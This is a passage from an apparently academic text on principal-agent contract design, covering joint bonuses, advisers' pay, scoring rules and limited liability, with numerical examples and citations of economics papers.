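Dividing the tasks among several managers wastes part of the stake. One manager with four tasks earns a rent of 0.27, while two managers with two tasks each earn a total rent of 1.33. This favors giving one manager many tasks, at least until the manager runs out of time or the cost of effort starts to rise.

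### Tasks that succeed or fail together

The saving from a joint bonus depends on the second task's result adding information about the agent's effort. Suppose the same luck, such as a strong or weak market, sometimes decides both tasks. When it does, two tasks given the same effort succeed or fail together. If the chance of shared luck is one half, the joint bonus rises from 4.17 to 4.55 and average pay from 2.67 to 3.27. If luck is always shared, the joint bonus is 5 and average pay is 4, the same as under pay per success. A joint bonus therefore probably saves much less for a regional manager with ten shops in one town than for one whose shops face different markets.

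### Bonuses too large to pay

If each success is worth 5, ten successes bring in only 50, so a principal with ten tasks may not be able to pay a bonus of 93.22 for succeeding at all of them. The principal can lower the bonus by asking for fewer successes. The table gives the smallest bonus that makes the agent work on all ten tasks.

| Successes required | Bonus | Chance of earning it | Average pay | Rent |
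|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.22 | 11% | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 26.73 | 38% | 10.04 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 15.03 | 68% | 10.18 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 14.19 | 88% | 12.48 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 37.84 | 97% | 36.60 | 26.60 |

Requiring eight successes instead of ten cuts the bonus by more than four fifths and raises average pay by less than 2%. Paying per success would cost 20 on average and up to 25 in a good year, and both amounts are higher than under the quota of eight.

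With a lower quota, such as seven, the agent's best alternative to working on all ten tasks becomes neglecting just one. The tenth task affects the bonus only if the other nine produce exactly six successes, which happens 18% of the time. With a quota of six, the tenth task matters only 7% of the time, so the bonus has to be very large to keep the agent working on everything.

In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023) look for the contract with the smallest maximum payment rather than the smallest average payment. In their model, a client such as a hospital buys a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, from a provider who secretly chooses how much training data to pay for. The client then tests the classifier on a fixed number of cases and pays according to how many it gets right.

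When the provider can only choose between a small and a large dataset, the best contract pays one fixed bonus for every score that is more likely with the large dataset. The bonus is

B = (c₂ − c₁) / d,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two datasets and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two datasets give to any set of scores. For the two tasks above, d is 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 and the cost difference is 2, which gives the joint bonus of 4.17 again. With ten tasks, the formula gives 12.13 for seven successes. That would be enough if the agent had to choose between all the work and none, but an agent who can neglect one task would do so.

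Saig and colleagues show that the bonus works like a statistical test of whether the score came from the small or the large dataset. The client pays the bonus for scores at which the most powerful test would conclude that the dataset was large. More test cases make the test more reliable, so the client can offer a smaller bonus and needs a smaller budget.

With more than two dataset sizes, a threshold is still best if a higher score is always stronger evidence of more data and the chance of reaching the threshold rises more and more slowly as spending increases. The provider's best alternative is then to buy slightly less data, so a contract that prevents this also prevents larger cuts. In tests on published learning curves, which record how accuracy improves with more data, more than 85% of the best contracts had a simple threshold. In the other cases, a simple threshold contract usually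 needed less than 1% more budget than the best one.

When the client overestimated even slightly how accurate the classifier could be, and so set the threshold too high, the provider bought the smallest dataset and accuracy collapsed. Setting the threshold too low reduced accuracy only a little.

Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, find the same weakness in a broader class of models, where the best incentive schemes are generally "fragile" and a small change can make effort collapse. In the two-task example, if one task costs the agent 1.05 instead of 1, an agent with a joint bonus of 4.17 stops working on both tasks, while an agent with 2.5 per success neglects only the more expensive one. The principal can guard against this by raising the joint bonus to 4.60, which keeps the agent working at costs of up to 1.10 per task and still costs the principal only 2.94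 on average.

When tasks differ, the principal could set a separate payment for each set of successes, but for a salesperson with 20 products that would mean more than a million payments. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020), in *The Complexity of Contracts*, prove that finding a contract within any fixed factor of the best one is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works. They also show that a plain share can secure a fixed, though possibly small, fraction of the first-best surplus if the agent is willing to take an action slightly worse for them than their best one.

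### When the agent sees the first result

So far the agent has chosen all effort before learning any results. Now suppose the agent sees the result of the first task before starting the second. Under a joint bonus, an agent who fails at the first task can no longer earn anything and stops working.

1. After a first success, continuing to work is worth 0.8B − 1 to the agent.
2. Work on the first task raises the chance of getting that far by 0.4, so the agent works on it only if 0.4(0.8B − 1) is at least 1.
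3. The joint bonus therefore has to be at least 4.375.

With the old bonus of 4.17, the agent would idle on the first task and work on the second only if the first happened to succeed. This would leave the agent 0.93 on average after the cost of effort, compared with 0.87 for working from the start. With the higher bonus, average pay is 2.80 and the average cost of effort is 1.80, so the rent is 1.

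A bonus paid only if every task succeeds leaves the agent a rent of 1, the same as for a single task, no matter how many tasks are done in sequence. This is far below the rent under pay per success, but the principal loses the agent's effort after an early failure, because the bonus can no longer be earned. With two tasks, the average number of successes falls from 1.60 to 1.52.

If the principal wants the agent to work on the second task even after failing the first, linking the tasks saves nothing. The agent then needs a bonus of 2.5 for succeeding on the second task alone. This leaves the agent an expected gain of 1 after a first failure, net of the cost of effort, so the bonus for two successes has to rise to 5.625. Average pay is then 4, the same as with pay per success. The principal prefers to let the agent give up after a first failure unless a success is worth more than 15. Hiding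 the first result until the end would allow the bonus of 4.17 again, if the agent could not guess how the first task went.

*Repeated Moral Hazard and Contracts with Memory* (Ohlendorf and Schmitz, 2012) studies an agent who can vary effort by small amounts in each of two periods, and a principal who must invest again to continue after the first. The best contract makes the agent work harder in the second period after a success than after a failure, even though the first result has no effect on the second period's chances. The agent earns a larger rent in the second period after a success, and this prospect motivates effort in the first. Agents who succeed in the first period are therefore more likely to succeed in the second, which an observer might attribute to talent even though the contract alone causes it.

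The threat to cut back after a failure works only if the principal sticks to it. In the two-task example, if the first task fails and a success is worth more than 5, the principal would rather offer a new bonus of 2.5 for the second task than let the agent idle. An agent who expects this second chance needs the more expensive contract from the start. The principal therefore earns about 4.65 if a success is worth 4.9, but only 4.16 if it is worth 5.1.

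Ohlendorf and Schmitz call a project "too good" to be financed when the principal turns it down because she couldn't credibly threaten to stop it after a failure. In their example, the agent's effort e equals the chance of success and costs the agent e²/2, and continuing costs the principal 0.12. A success is worth 0.70 in one project and 0.68 in the other. After a failure, the principal could earn 0.1225 from a second try at the better project, just enough to cover the 0.12, but only 0.1156 at the weaker one. She can therefore credibly threaten to stop only the weaker project, which earns her 0.157 overall, while the better one earns 0.147. If starting either project cost 0.15, she would fund the weaker one and turn down the better one.

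This result depends on the principal being unable to commit. A company that runs many similar projects might follow through on a threat in order to protect its reputation.

### An agent who learns that one task is hopeless

An agent may also learn before starting work that effort on one task would be useless. In Bougheas and Wang's model, the agent signs the contract and then privately learns, for each of two projects, whether effort can affect its chance of success. If it can't, the project succeeds with the low probability p₀.

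Suppose an agent has two projects, each with a success probability p₀ of 0.1 without work. Work raises this to 0.8 at a cost of 1, but only half of all projects respond to effort. If only one of the agent's projects responds, both are unlikely to succeed, so a bonus paid only for two successes gives the agent little reason to work on it. To get the agent to work on it anyway, the joint bonus would have to be 14.29, which costs 2.89 on average. A bonus of 1.43 per success also gets the agent to work on every project that responds, and costs only 1.29 on average.

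The payment for one success cannot be more than half the payment for two, or an agent with two good projects would work on only one. If it is less than half, the investor must raise the payment for two successes to keep an agent with one good project working. In this example the best contract pays in exact proportion to the number of successes, so the investor holds a share of the output.

Pay per success is the cheaper way to get work on every responsive project if p₀ is below μ(p₁ − p₀), where μ is the chance that a project responds to effort. The principal could instead offer a smaller joint bonus of 3.17, which motivates work only when both projects respond. This is the best choice when a success is worth between 1.52 and 2.15. Below that range the principal pays for no effort, and above it pay per success is best. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.4, a joint bonus is always cheaper, because a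 project that doesn't respond to effort still succeeds often enough to make the bonus worth working for.

### Agents who dislike risk

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses*, note that pay both rewards work and allocates risk, and that these functions conflict when the agent is risk-averse. The apparent risk of a joint bonus, which pays nothing 36% of the time even when the agent works on both tasks, does not by itself make pay per success better.

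Suppose the agent's utility from a payment is the payment's square root, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and working on a task lowers utility by 1. If the agent's next best option is worth nothing, the cheapest contract pays 17.36 for two successes and nothing for one, or 11.11 on average. A contract that pays the same amount for each success would have to pay 22.13 per success, or 35.41 on average. Even with a risk-averse agent, exactly one success is more likely when the agent idles than when it works on both tasks.

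The principal pays more for partial success as the agent's alternative to the job improves. If the alternative is worth 1, the principal has to make the job more attractive and does so partly by paying 0.39 for one success, with 19.14 for two. If it is worth 2, the payments are 6.25 for one success and 25 for two.

As on a single project, a good alternative can remove the extra cost of giving a risk-neutral agent incentives. If the agent could gain 2 elsewhere, linking the tasks saves nothing.

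### One task each for a team

The joint bonus saves the principal money because a single agent controls all the tasks. Suppose instead that two agents have one task each, with the same chances and costs as before, and the principal pays each a bonus only if both tasks succeed. An agent whose colleague works needs a bonus of 3.125 to work too, because 0.4 × 0.8 × 3.125 = 1. Each agent then receives 2 on average, so the principal pays 4 in total, the same as with individual bonuses. If each agent expects the other to idle, working raises an agent's average pay by only 0.5 but costs 1, so both may idle.

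Bougheas and Wang use this problem to explain why investment firms differ. A manager who can look after many projects alone needs almost no rent per project if the contract pays only when enough of them succeed. If the manager has to delegate the projects, each delegate's work mostly benefits the others, and somebody has to supervise them. Paying each delegate for their own project avoids this. Banks, which raise money mostly through debt such as deposits, resemble the manager who can look after every project alone, while private equity funds share their profits with investors.

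*Anonymous Contracts* (Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which an agent who makes no effort never succeeds. The principal can then pay each agent just enough to cover the cost of effort, leaving no rent. But two agents who both succeed half the time, at costs of 0.1 and 0.01, would receive 0.2 and 0.02 for the same result. Anonymous contracts avoid such differences by paying all successful agents the same amount, which may depend on how many succeed.

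If the payment depends on the number of successes, the result can be unpredictable. Suppose a success is worth 1 and the principal pays an agent 0.5 for being the only one to succeed and nothing if both succeed. If they work, one agent succeeds 2% of the time at a cost of 0.01, and the other succeeds 99% of the time at a cost of 0.495. Each agent prefers to stay out if the other works. The principal earns 0.495 if the more capable agent works and 0.01 if the other one does.

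If the principal pays a fixed amount for every success, each agent's choice no longer depends on what the others do, so only one result is possible. Agents whose cost per expected success is below the payment work, and the rest do not. Brüstle and colleagues prove, for example, that if no agent's cost exceeds 60% of their expected output, some fixed payment earns the principal at least 40% of the first-best surplus. The guarantee weakens as costs approach the value of the output and as the agents' chances of success differ more. Under limited liability, payments that vary with the number of successes cannot offer a much better guarantee in the worst case.

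## An adviser who recommends going ahead or stopping

In the cases so far, the agent's work made success more likely. An adviser instead helps the principal decide whether to start the project, without changing the project itself. Even a project that can only succeed or fail then has a third outcome, which is that it never starts, so the contract needs a third payment.

Suppose a company is considering a project that would gain $1 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. The chance of success is 0.25. Without advice, the company would drop the project and get nothing, because going ahead would lose $0.5 million on average. An adviser can pay c to find out for certain whether the project would succeed. The study would reveal a $1 million gain one time in four, so it is worth $0.25 million to the company and is efficient if c is less than that. The company cannot see whether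 the adviser did the study, and it learns the project's result only if the project goes ahead.

### The cheapest pay for advice

The contract sets a payment s for a project that succeeds, d for advising against the project, and f for a project that fails. None of them may be negative. The adviser compares:

- do the study and report honestly: 0.25s + 0.75d − c
- skip the study and recommend going ahead: 0.25s + 0.75f
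- skip the study and advise against: d

The adviser does at least as well by studying the project as by blindly recommending it if d − f ≥ 4c/3, and at least as well as by blindly advising against it if s − d ≥ 4c. Each dollar paid for failure raises both other payments by a dollar, so the company sets f = 0. The lowest payments that meet both conditions are then 16c/3 for success, 4c/3 for advising against and nothing for failure. Average pay is 0.25 × 16c/3 + 0.75 × 4c/3 = 7c/3, and subtracting the study's cost c leaves the adviser a rent of 4c/3.

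*Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise* (Gromb and Martimort, 2007) derives these payments for tests that can be wrong. If the prior chance of success is ν and the test is right with probability θ, the payments are c/[ν(1 − ν)(2θ − 1)] for success and c/[(1 − ν)(2θ − 1)] for advising against the project. The adviser's rent equals the second payment, because an adviser who learned nothing could always collect it by advising against the project. This rent rises as the test becomes less reliable, so the company pays more.

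A bonus paid only for success gives the adviser no reason to do the study. With d = f = 0, an adviser who does the study earns 0.25s − c, while one who recommends every project earns 0.25s. Both succeed a quarter of the time, so success has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a larger bonus doesn't help. The study is useful because it stops the projects that would fail, which a success bonus doesn't reward.

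### Why straight-line pay costs more

If the adviser could bear losses, a simple share would work. The company would give the adviser a fraction 4c of its gain or loss. With a study costing $30,000 (c = 0.03), the adviser would receive $120,000 for a success, pay $120,000 for a failure and get nothing for a dropped project. The adviser's average pay would just cover the cost of the study, and a recommendation made without the study would lose the adviser money on average. The company would pay $30,000 on average and keep the whole surplus.

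Limited liability rules out the charge for failure. If the company replaced the negative payment with zero, the share would become a success-only bonus and the adviser would skip the study. To keep pay affine in its gain, the company has to add 4c to every payment. The cheapest such pay is therefore 8c for success, 4c for advising against and 0 for failure, or 5c on average.

| Contract, for a $30,000 study | Success | Advises against | Failure | Average pay | Company keeps |
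|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, if losses were allowed | $120,000 | $0 | −$120,000 | $30,000 | $220,000 |
| Cheapest payments | $160,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $70,000 | $180,000 |
| Cheapest affine pay | $240,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

The company hires the adviser on the cheapest terms if the study costs less than about $107,000. With affine pay the limit is $50,000.

The two contracts differ because a linear contract must change pay at the same rate for gains and losses, while the incentive problem doesn't require this. The adviser must be paid c/ν more for success than for advising against, and c/(1 − ν) more for advising against than for failure. If the project gains G or loses L, these payments lie on a line only if c/(νG) = c/((1 − ν)L), or νG = (1 − ν)L. The contracts therefore coincide only when the project's prior expected value is zero. In the example, this would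 require a 50% chance of success, and both contracts would then pay 4c for success, 2c for advising against and 0 for failure.

### Bad advice from the cheaper contract

The cheaper contract works well if the study always gives a clear answer. But suppose the evidence is partial and the adviser thinks the project has a 40% chance of success. The adviser expects to earn 0.4 × $160,000 = $64,000 by recommending it and $40,000 by advising against it, so the adviser recommends it. The company then loses $200,000 on average, before paying the adviser.

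Under the cheapest contract, an adviser recommends going ahead whenever the chance of success exceeds (4c/3)/(16c/3) = 0.25, while the company wants to go ahead only above 0.5. Gromb and Martimort show that the cutoff equals the prior because this contract leaves an adviser who has learned nothing indifferent between the two recommendations. Any evidence that raises the chance above the prior therefore leads the adviser to recommend going ahead. Affine pay puts the cutoff at 4c/8c = 0.5, where the company wants it.

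A company that expects partial evidence can allow for it. Suppose a $10,000 study finds a sure success 15% of the time, a sure failure 60% of the time, and a project with a 40% chance of success the other 25% of the time.

| Contract, for a $10,000 study | Success | Advises against | Advice at a 40% chance | Average gain from projects | Average pay | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest of all | $66,667 | $16,667 | Go | $100,000 | $26,667 | $73,333 |
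| Cheapest that stops the 40% projects | $111,111 | $44,444 | Stop | $150,000 | $54,444 | $95,556 |
| Cheapest affine pay | $133,333 | $66,667 | Stop | $150,000 | $76,667 | $73,333 |

The middle contract is best here because it sets the adviser's cutoff at 0.4, which stops the bad projects while keeping pay low. If the study cost more than $18,000, the company would do better to accept the bad advice, because correcting it would cost more in pay than the bad projects lose.

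### Honest advice whatever the adviser believes

The middle contract relies on the company knowing that the doubtful projects have a 40% chance of success. If some had a 45% chance, the adviser would recommend those too. A company that wants good advice whatever the adviser believes has fewer contracts to choose from. In the example, the company is indifferent between going ahead and stopping when the chance of success is 0.5, so the adviser must be indifferent there too. Otherwise, a belief slightly above or below 0.5 would lead to the wrong advice. This requires 0.5s + 0.5f = d, which means the three payments lie on a straight line.

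Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, prove a general version. An expert recommends one of several actions and predicts its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation, observes the outcome and pays the expert, but never learns what another action would have led to. The payment scheme is proper if honest reports are best for the expert whatever the expert believes. Apart from some edge cases, proper schemes have two features:

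- The expert's average pay can depend on the prediction only through the expected value of the recommended action.
- For any given report, pay is affine in the value the principal obtains, with a slope that is never negative.

Rewarding an accurate prediction of anything else would distort the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this with the Brier score, a standard reward for forecasts, which gives 1 for certainty about an outcome that occurs. Suppose the best action is equally likely to lead to any of four outcomes, and another action always leads to a bad one. An honest forecast scores 1/4 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad action. The expert recommends the bad action because its result is easier to predict.

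Proper schemes in effect offer the expert shares in the project at a schedule of rising prices. In a simple version, an expert who reports an expected value of m receives m shares at a total price of m²/2. If the true expected value is 0.6, reporting 0.6 earns the expert 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18 on average, while reporting 0.4 or 0.8 earns 0.16. The expert buys until the next share costs more than it is worth, so the number of shares bought reveals the expected value. Holding shares also gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action.

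With limited liability, the principal would have to add enough base pay to cover the price of the shares and any loss on them. In the $30,000 example, this base pay is the $120,000 the adviser receives for advising against the project. The theorem concerns whether the advice is honest, not how much the principal pays for that honesty. It also shows that no expert may profit from the project's failure, so a firm that consults several experts cannot let any of them bet against it.

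Contracts other than affine pay can also get honest advice if the principal can learn what would have happened to a dropped project. An investor, for example, can see how a stock performed without having bought it. *Contracts for acquiring information* (2021) studies a financial adviser with limited liability, who can't buy a share of the investment for a fixed fee because the adviser's pay would be negative if the asset fell. The best contract in that setting combines a share of the return, a payment that depends on how the market turned out, and a further distortion.

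In the company's case, such a contract without the distortion would pay 4c for correct advice, whether to go ahead or to stop, and nothing for wrong advice. The adviser's cutoff would still be 0.5, and average pay would fall from 5c to 4c.

### An expert with unknown sources

The company in the example knows the cost of the study and how much it can reveal. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principal knows neither in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*. They look for the scheme with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the first-best surplus and what the principal ends up with.

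Let H be the value of the best information before subtracting its cost, and suppose one expert receives a share α of the profit. Two situations are critical:

- If the information is free, the principal gives away αH that it could have kept.
- If the information costs slightly more than αH, the expert doesn't get it, and the principal loses almost (1 − α)H.

The larger of these losses is smallest when α is one half, so the principal gives the expert half the profit, and the principal's regret is at most half of H. For the $30,000 study, H is $250,000. An adviser who could bear losses would do the study for half the profit, and the company would keep $125,000, which is $95,000 less than the first best.

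With n experts, each gets 1/(n + 1) of the profit, and the worst regret is n/(n + 1) of H. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other scheme achieves this bound. They look at the equilibrium that is best for the principal, since several experts might otherwise all wait for each other to do the work. (Gabriel Carroll's theorem on workers with unknown options, in the next section, uses a related worst-case argument.)

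The guarantee is weak when there are many experts. With nine, the principal gives away 90% of the profit and may still regret 90% of H. The bound improves if the experts are known to have the same sources at the same cost, and if every piece of information is either essential or redundant. Two such experts should get 40% and 20% of the profit instead of a third each, which lowers the worst regret from 67% to 60% of H. The larger share motivates one expert when a single low-cost piece of information is enough, and the smaller share motivates the other when the project needs two low-cost pieces.

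Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the principal can't use linear pay with limited liability, because the principal's result may be negative and the expert would then have to pay. They add that this concern disappears if the principal can always walk away with 0. For the company, this would mean being able to abandon a failing project at no cost. Being able to walk away only before the project starts is not enough, because a blind recommendation can still lead to a loss, and an expert who doesn't share that loss will make the recommendation.

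As in Sappington's model, selling the project to the expert fails if the expert can quit after learning that the project is bad. *Buying Opinions* (2022) shows that other contracts can still get the information efficiently, provided payments can be negative. If payments can't be negative and the expert's next best option is poor enough, the principal can't get the information efficiently.

### Paying for a forecast

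Sometimes the principal wants only a forecast and will learn the truth regardless of it. For example, a student might grade another student's essay that a teacher will also grade. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) studies which reward gives a forecaster the strongest reason to make an effort when the reward must be between zero and a fixed maximum.

For a single quantity, the best reward is a bet on whether the result will be above or below the prior mean, with odds that make an uninformed forecaster indifferent between the two sides. If an event has a prior chance of 0.25, the forecaster can choose between a payment of 1 if it happens and a payment of 1/3 if it doesn't. Without information, either bet is worth 0.25 on average. A forecaster who knows the answer gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, so effort adds 0.25. To cover an effort cost of c, the principal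 scales the payments so that the larger is 4c, and pays 2c on average.

This is slightly less than the 7c/3 that the adviser costs, because an adviser who wrongly advises against a good project still gets paid, while a forecaster who bets against an event that happens does not. Like the adviser's contract, the forecaster's bet only gives a reason to report which side of the prior the evidence points to, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.4 and one who is certain choose the same bet. Li and colleagues note that a very small change to the reward would make full honesty strictly best, but the incentive to report the extra detail would be just as small.

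The best bet has the advantage that the principal needs to know only the prior mean. The quadratic rule, which like the Brier score pays less as the squared error grows, needs no prior but can give much weaker incentives. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and effort moves the forecaster's belief to either 0.45 or 0.55. Effort is worth 0.05 under the best bet and 0.0025 under the quadratic rule, so the quadratic rule would need a maximum reward 20 times as large to give the same incentive.

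For an essay with several graded elements, Li and colleagues find that averaging a separate score for each element can also do badly. A simple scheme lets the student choose one element after reading the essay and scores only that element. Its incentive is always within a factor of 8 of the best. As with a joint bonus for several tasks, linking the elements gives stronger incentives than paying for each one separately. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies the same bounded-reward problem for forecasters who dislike risk.

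### A second test

Linking does not always help with advice. In Gromb and Martimort's model, when a company wants two tests and goes ahead only if both are positive, an adviser who runs both earns more than twice the rent of an adviser who runs one. If the project has a 25% prior chance of success and each test is right 90% of the time, the rent rises from 1.7 to 18.3 times the cost of a test.

A second test can only change the adviser's recommendation from going ahead to stopping, so to get the adviser to run it, the company has to pay much more for a recommendation to stop. That makes it tempting to run no tests and advise against everything, so the company has to raise the payment for success as well. A joint bonus, by contrast, saved the company money because failing at one task put the reward for the others at risk.

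Two advisers with one test each are cheaper than one adviser running both, because the company can pay each only if their reports agree and either the project succeeds or the company drops it. But the advisers might agree on a report in advance, and the company might bribe one to disagree so it can pay the other less. If both kinds of collusion are possible, Gromb and Martimort find the company does better with a single adviser.

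### Do managers with limited liability take more risk?

Whether the adviser recommends going ahead too often or too rarely depends on the prior chance of success. In the example, the adviser does so too often, which fits the common view that people who cannot lose money take too many risks. If the prior were 75%, the cheapest payments would be 16c/3 for success and 4c for advising against, and the adviser would recommend going ahead only if the updated chance of success were above 75%. The adviser would then advise against a project with an updated chance of 60%, even though the company would want it to go ahead.

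Malcomson (2010), in *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?*, finds the same ambiguity for managers who choose from a whole range of decisions. The question arose because many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on bonuses for executives with limited liability. Malcomson objects that the firm's owner writes the contract and can allow for the effect of limited liability on risk-taking.

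In the main example, a manager bids to supply a customer. A higher bid earns more if the customer accepts but is less likely to succeed, and the manager can first make an effort to learn what the customer would pay. Affine pay leads the manager to choose the right bid, but with a floor on pay it is an expensive way to motivate the research. The owner saves money by paying less for the bids that a manager who did no research would be likely to make. Two cases show how this affects risk:

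- If research reveals a minimum that the customer would pay, informed managers tend to bid higher. The owner cuts the pay for low bids, and managers then bid too high.
- If research reveals a maximum, informed managers tend to bid lower. The owner cuts the pay for high bids, and managers then bid too low, as if they disliked risk.

Some distortion is worthwhile in either case, because a bid slightly away from the best one loses very little. The same reasoning applies to Sappington's cuts in output.

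Malcomson also gives a reason for monotone pay that does not depend on tampering. If the manager earned more from a lower successful bid than from a higher one, the manager would never make the higher bid, because the customer is at least as likely to accept the lower one. The owner therefore loses nothing by setting pay that never falls as the return rises.

The case for straight-line pay becomes stronger as the stakes grow. Malcomson cites a 1998 result by the economist Peter Diamond that if only straight-line pay leads to efficient decisions, the best contract approaches a straight line as the project becomes large compared with the cost of the research. The extra pay then matters less than the quality of the decisions. The result doesn't hold if other contracts also lead to the right decisions, as the middle contract does for projects with a 40% chance. Malcomson's own exception is a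 firm that has to win a contract to survive, such as Rolls-Royce with its RB211 jet engine in the 1970s.

### Pay that discourages bold projects

An agent who chooses between projects may prefer a safe one with a middling result if that result pays well. Chade and Swinkels (2025), in *Initiative*, study an agent who can take a safe project that needs no effort or work on a risky one. Their example resembles the salesperson's choice between an easy client with a small order and a difficult one who might place a large order.

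In a simplified version of their numerical example, the safe project always produces the middle result. The risky project has these chances:

| Effort on the risky project | Cost | Low result | Middle result | High result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Moderate | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent in this example dislikes risk. If the principal could forbid the safe project, the cheapest contract would pay about 0.1 for a low result, 3.5 for a middle one and 4.4 for a high one, at an average cost of 2.63. But an agent free to choose would take the safe project and collect 3.5 every time. To prevent this, the principal cuts the middle payment to about 0.5 and raises the low and high payments to about 0.2 and 9.6, which brings the average cost to 3.42.

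The same problem makes a share unattractive when the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability. Suppose the three results are worth 0, 2 and 10 to the principal. A bonus of 4 for the high result motivates moderate effort, and the safe project earns the agent nothing. Average output is 4 and average pay is 1.33, so the principal keeps 2.67. A share must be at least 50% for the agent to choose moderate effort over the safe project, since 4α − 1 must be at least 2α. At 50%, the principal keeps 2, which it could also get by paying nothing and accepting the safe project.

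Chade and Swinkels find exceptions to their pattern. The principal may punish very low results more harshly than before if discouraging the safe project also weakens the agent's reason to work, and may reward very high results less if it strengthens that reason. Discouraging the safe project also tends to add most to the cost of motivating moderate effort, because middle results are good evidence of both moderate effort and playing safe. The principal often responds by settling for the safe project or asking for more effort, a pattern Chade and Swinkels call "go big or go home".

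Fear of failure can also stop an adviser from proposing good projects, because others see when a recommended project fails but not when a good one goes unproposed. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) show in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* that the cheapest way to encourage an adviser who worries about reputation to recommend projects is to pay only after failure.

Suppose a company wants its adviser to recommend every project with at least a 50% chance of success. For a project with exactly a 50% chance, the adviser needs another $10,000 on average to overcome the fear of looking incompetent. The company could provide this by paying $20,000 only if the project succeeds, or $20,000 only if it fails. But the adviser also recommends many better projects. If the adviser's estimate of the chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, recommended projects succeed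 75% of the time. The success bonus therefore costs an average of $15,000 per recommendation, and the failure payment only $5,000. Most of the success bonus goes to projects that the adviser would have recommended anyway.

The rule that no expert may profit from failure assumes the expert cares only about pay, so it doesn't rule out this payment, which offsets part of a loss of reputation. Lukyanov and colleagues find that the company should never offset the loss completely, because the last projects it would gain by doing so are worth almost nothing to it. In practice, the payment might be a promise not to fire or demote the adviser.

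The result also requires that the adviser already has an opinion. If the adviser must first do a study, paying for failure rewards a recommendation made without one, and each dollar paid for failure adds a dollar to average pay.

### A bonus for launching

Software companies face these problems when engineers propose new features. An engineer spends effort building and testing a feature, and the company launches it if the test shows a significant improvement. Useless features sometimes pass by chance, so a bonus for every launch might encourage engineers to test them. A share of the feature's long-run value is less safe than it seems, because limited liability protects the engineer from much of the loss if a harmful feature passes the test.

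Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of pay in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*. In their model, the feature has either a default value that everyone knows or an alternative value that only the engineer knows. The company can charge the engineer for a harmful feature, but only up to a cap. They call their contracts affine, but the fixed part is a launch bonus, and an engineer whose feature fails the test gets nothing. They judge a contract by the share of the company's full-information profit that it guarantees, whatever the alternative value is.

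In the main numerical case, the alternative value applies with a probability of 60%, the engineer's cost is 0.5 and the company's cost is 0.25. If the default value is 0, the best contract is a launch bonus of about 1.3 with no share of the value. This contract guarantees the company about 62% of the full-information profit, and no other monotone contract guarantees more. A useless feature passes the test only 2.5% of the time, so the bonus doesn't tempt anyone to test one.

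If the default value is 1.8, a pure launch bonus is still the best affine contract and guarantees 54.60%. The best monotone contract guarantees 55.22%. It pays slightly less than the bonus for features just good enough to be worth testing and more for valuable ones. It does better only in the worst case, because the company earns more with the launch bonus whenever the alternative value is at least 1.8. A share of the value without a bonus would guarantee only a third.

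The bonus works well because a more valuable feature raises the engineer's expected pay only by making a launch more likely. Value sharing also pays more per launch when the feature is more valuable, so the engineer keeps more of the gain from very good features.

When the default value is high, testing can be worthwhile even if the alternative is very harmful, because the test will almost certainly catch it. Moderately harmful features are more dangerous, since they pass more often. The company then needs the engineer to share in the losses, and the best contract depends on the cap:

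- If the cap is low, no contract guarantees the company a positive share of the full-information profit.
- If it is somewhat higher, any contract with a positive guarantee combines a launch bonus with a share of the value.
- If it is high, only a pure share can provide a positive guarantee.

Even with a higher cap, a positive guarantee may be out of reach if the engineer bears much of the cost of testing.

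If the engineer may know about any mix of possible values, no contract of this kind has a positive guarantee. If the company cares only about features with a large enough expected surplus, a positive guarantee becomes possible, and the best contract combines a launch bonus with a share. A bonus alone would fail because some features are occasionally very valuable but seldom pass the test, while a share alone would give the engineer too much of the gain from the best features.

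## A worker with options the employer has not foreseen

Until now the principal has usually known every action the agent could take. If the agent may have others, the case for a share of the output is much stronger. A bonus for one result also rewards unforeseen ways of reaching it, such as taking reckless risks, while a share rewards an unforeseen action only in proportion to its output.

### Gambling for the top grade

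In the example with outputs of 0, 1 and 7, a bonus of 3 for an output of 7 motivates hard work and leaves the principal 3.5, while the best share leaves 3. Now suppose an agent who has produced 1 can stake it on a gamble that yields 7 one time in seven and nothing otherwise. The gamble leaves average output unchanged, but it turns an unpaid result into a chance of the bonus. The agent now compares:

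- hard work: a 6/7 chance of an output of 7, worth 6/7 × 3 − 2 = 0.57
- moderate work: a 4/7 chance of an output of 7, worth 4/7 × 3 − 1 = 0.71

The agent switches to moderate work, and the principal keeps 4 − 12/7 = 2.29, less than the 3 from a share.

Gambling makes any bonus for the top grade equivalent to a share of output. Output after a gamble is either 0 or 7, so an action with an average output of R produces 7 with probability R/7. A bonus of B then pays BR/7 on average, the same as a share of B/7. The bonus of 3 is equivalent to a 43% share, but the agent works hard only for a share of at least 50%. The bonus has to rise to 3.5, which leaves the principal 3 on average.

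The bonus of 3.5 is still no worse for the principal than the 50% share. It leaves the principal 3 if the agent can gamble and 3.08 if not. An unsure principal does better with a bonus of 3.5 than with 3 if the chance that the agent can gamble is above about 37%.

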